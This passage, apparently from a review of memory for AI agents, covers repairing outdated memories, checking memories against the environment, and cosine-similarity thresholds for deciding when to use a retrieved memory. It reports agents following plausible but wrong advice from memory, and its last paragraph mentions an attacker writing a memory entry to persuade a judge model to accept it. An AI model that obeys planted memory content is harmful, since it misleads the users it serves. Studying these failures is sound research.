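4. It arranges the steps for the agent and adds memories until they reach a token limit.

With MATE, the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models completed 81.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, about 9 points more than with no memory, and the larger completed 93.3%, about 6 points more. Only the larger model's gain over no memory was statistically significant. Both models completed far more tasks with MATE than with the unrepaired trajectories, and MATE's memories were about a tenth as long as the originals.

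Rewriting the commands accounted for most of the improvement. Without that step, the smaller model's success rate fell to 51.5%. A bare list of the updated commands, averaging 290 tokens, gave success rates of 79.1% and 91.8%, so the extra detail about situations and results added little.

MATE did not improve results when the memories contained nothing outdated. With freshly recorded memories, the smaller model succeeded on 79.9% of tasks with full trajectories and 76.9% with MATE. On a travel-planning benchmark, where a plan must satisfy many constraints at once, the larger model passed 11.3% of tests with full trajectories and 6.4% with MATE.

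MATE checks the form of a command but not whether the procedure suits the task. If the search returned instructions for cooling an object that the agent should heat, MATE would put them into the current format and pass them on.

A different kind of check compares a memory with the environment it describes. In *Grounding Agent Memory*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) assigned this check to a second agent, which works after each task and can read the environment but not change it. Before storing a claim about a database, for example, the second agent can run a query to see whether the relevant field still exists. It can also test whether a rule holds for records that the first agent never looked at.

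The researchers tested the system with 40 questions about a database whose structure changed halfway through. The agent answered 39% correctly with no memory, 70% with an ordinary memory and 73% with the checked memory. Most of the improvement from 39% to 73%, which is the comparison in the paper's abstract, came from having a memory at all. The checked memory's extra three points are well within the margin of error, although its results varied less between runs. A memory can also become outdated between the check and its next use.

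The simplest option is to leave the check to the agent that will use the memory. *MemGuard* (2026) stores the conditions under which each memory applies, and its prompt instructs the agent to confirm that they hold before using the memory. Agents may follow bad advice too readily for this to work reliably. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave five models plausible but wrong advice for tasks on websites. The model's first action followed the advice in 63% to 72% of cases. On the tasks where Qwen3.5-27B's first action did so, its success rate fell from 49.0% to 23.5%. The losses were statistically clear for only two of the five models. The researchers had also selected tasks that were sensitive to memory, so losses on ordinary tasks are probably smaller.

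Instructions to be careful have had mixed results. In one test in *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), the prompt included notes on how far each memory should influence the answer and told the model to acknowledge the memories without adopting them. The model still failed 42.5% of the time. STRATA's warnings about opposite procedures seemed to work better, perhaps because each warning included an alternative procedure.

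### Deciding to use no memory

Some agents do better with no memory, even when the search finds the right case. Chen and colleagues repeated the REM comparison with five models, and the two strongest did worse with the retrieved document than with no memory. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 52.5% to 50.5%. Given a document about the correct past repair, they scored 42.4% and 50.5%, still lower than with no memory. Each figure comes from a single run of 99 tasks, so the pattern needs confirming, but a model that can find a bug unaided has less to gain from an old case and can still be distracted by it.

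Refusing all memory also discards useful information. In *What to Admit and How to Present*, removing the memory system reduced misleading answers to zero, but accuracy on tasks that depended on a user's preferences fell to 1.0%.

The usual compromise is a threshold: the system shows a case only if its cosine similarity with the query is high enough. The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Iscan (2026), in *Learning When to Remember*, scores a memory system for coding agents by adding 2 points for a memory that leads to a verified fix and subtracting 4 for a harmful one. If p is the chance that a memory is right, and using no memory scores zero, then using it pays when

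2p > 4(1 − p)

which means p must exceed two thirds. To apply this rule, a designer has to know what chance of being right goes with a given cosine. In the training-data search by Spiesberger and colleagues, 60% to 85% of the sampled matches with a cosine above 0.8 were true equivalents, a range that extends to both sides of two thirds.

No single cosine similarity threshold works for every task. *TAME* (2026) sets its threshold at 0.30 for science questions, 0.50 for tool use, 0.60 for mathematics and 0.65 for code. A stricter threshold also discards useful cases. *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (2025) tried thresholds from 0.75 to 0.95 and found that the system rejected more old plans that would have worked as the threshold rose. A stricter threshold may not improve the results either. When Chen, Bai and Yuille raised the threshold on 684 website tasks, the effect of memory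 went from −1.9 to −2.3 percentage points for one model and from +1.7 to −1.7 for another.

A high similarity threshold mostly selects near-copies. In *GitOfThoughts*, Shekar, H S and Krishnan (2026) gave two Qwen2.5 models one worked example for each of about 200 hard mathematical problems and varied how closely the example matched the problem.

| Worked example | Average cosine | Change in accuracy, 7 billion parameters | Change in accuracy, 32 billion parameters |
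|---|---|---|---|
| The same problem | 1.00 | +12.0 points | +28.5 points |
| The same problem, reworded | 0.95 | +13.5 | +22.5 |
| Same method, different numbers | 0.72 | −4.1 | −3.6 |
| Same subject | 0.22 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Unrelated | 0.12 | −2.5 | +1.0 |

Only the changes in the first two rows are unlikely to be due to chance. Shekar and colleagues conclude that memory helps above a cosine of about 0.8, where the model can retrieve the answer instead of learning a method. A threshold of 0.8 would not have hurt these two models, because they gained nothing from examples with the same method. A more capable model might learn from such examples, which the same threshold would exclude.

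A threshold also doesn't help when a near-miss scores higher than the right answer, as the drain case and the flipped inequality both did. It can't remove the near-miss without removing the right answer too, and if it falls between the two scores, it keeps only the near-miss.

Similarity also predicted usefulness poorly when researchers measured usefulness directly. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer questions with and without a particular stored web page, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Across 1,157 pairs of page and question, the correlation between cosine similarity and the page's effect on the score was 0.09. In 84.8% of the pairs, adding the page did not change the score, which limits how strong any correlation could be. The questions asked for facts, so the figure may not hold for procedures.

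A memory with a low similarity score can also be useful. Suppose a user once mentioned a nut allergy and now asks for a recipe. The old remark may share no words with the request, but the system needs it to choose a safe recipe. *Jetriever* (2026) cites a test of 125 such indirect requests, in which GPT-5-mini scored 84.0% when its prompt contained the relevant memory. When a simple embedding search had to find the memory first, the score was at most 16.0%.

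Iscan's system decides whether to rely on a retrieved memory by considering its similarity, the gap between the two best scores, whether commands, file paths and error traces match, and how often similar memories have misled the agent. Iscan developed it after seeing a coding agent apply old fixes to errors that only looked familiar. For example, a locked database and an outdated database structure produced almost identical error logs but needed different repairs.

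On 32 such look-alike cases, a plain search always supplied a memory, and 75% of these counted as false positives. Iscan's system correctly declined all 32. But in a larger test of 56 cases, it declined every one, including the 42.9% for which it should have used a memory. A program that always declined would have scored the same on both tests. In a replay of 80 recorded decisions, Iscan's system declined only 35% of the time and produced no false positives, while plain search had a false-positive rate of 17.5%. These were small tests with fixed labels and no live agent, so they don't show whether the system would help an agent fix more bugs.

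A language model could also make this decision if it were allowed to answer that no candidate fits. Rashid and Kellis told their judges that exactly one candidate was right, and REM's reranker always has to choose one, so neither study shows how well a judge can reject every candidate. An attacker might also write an entry that persuades the judge to accept it. A useful test would include some queries with an analogue in the store and others with only near-misses, and count the bad cases the judge accepts and the good ones it rejects.
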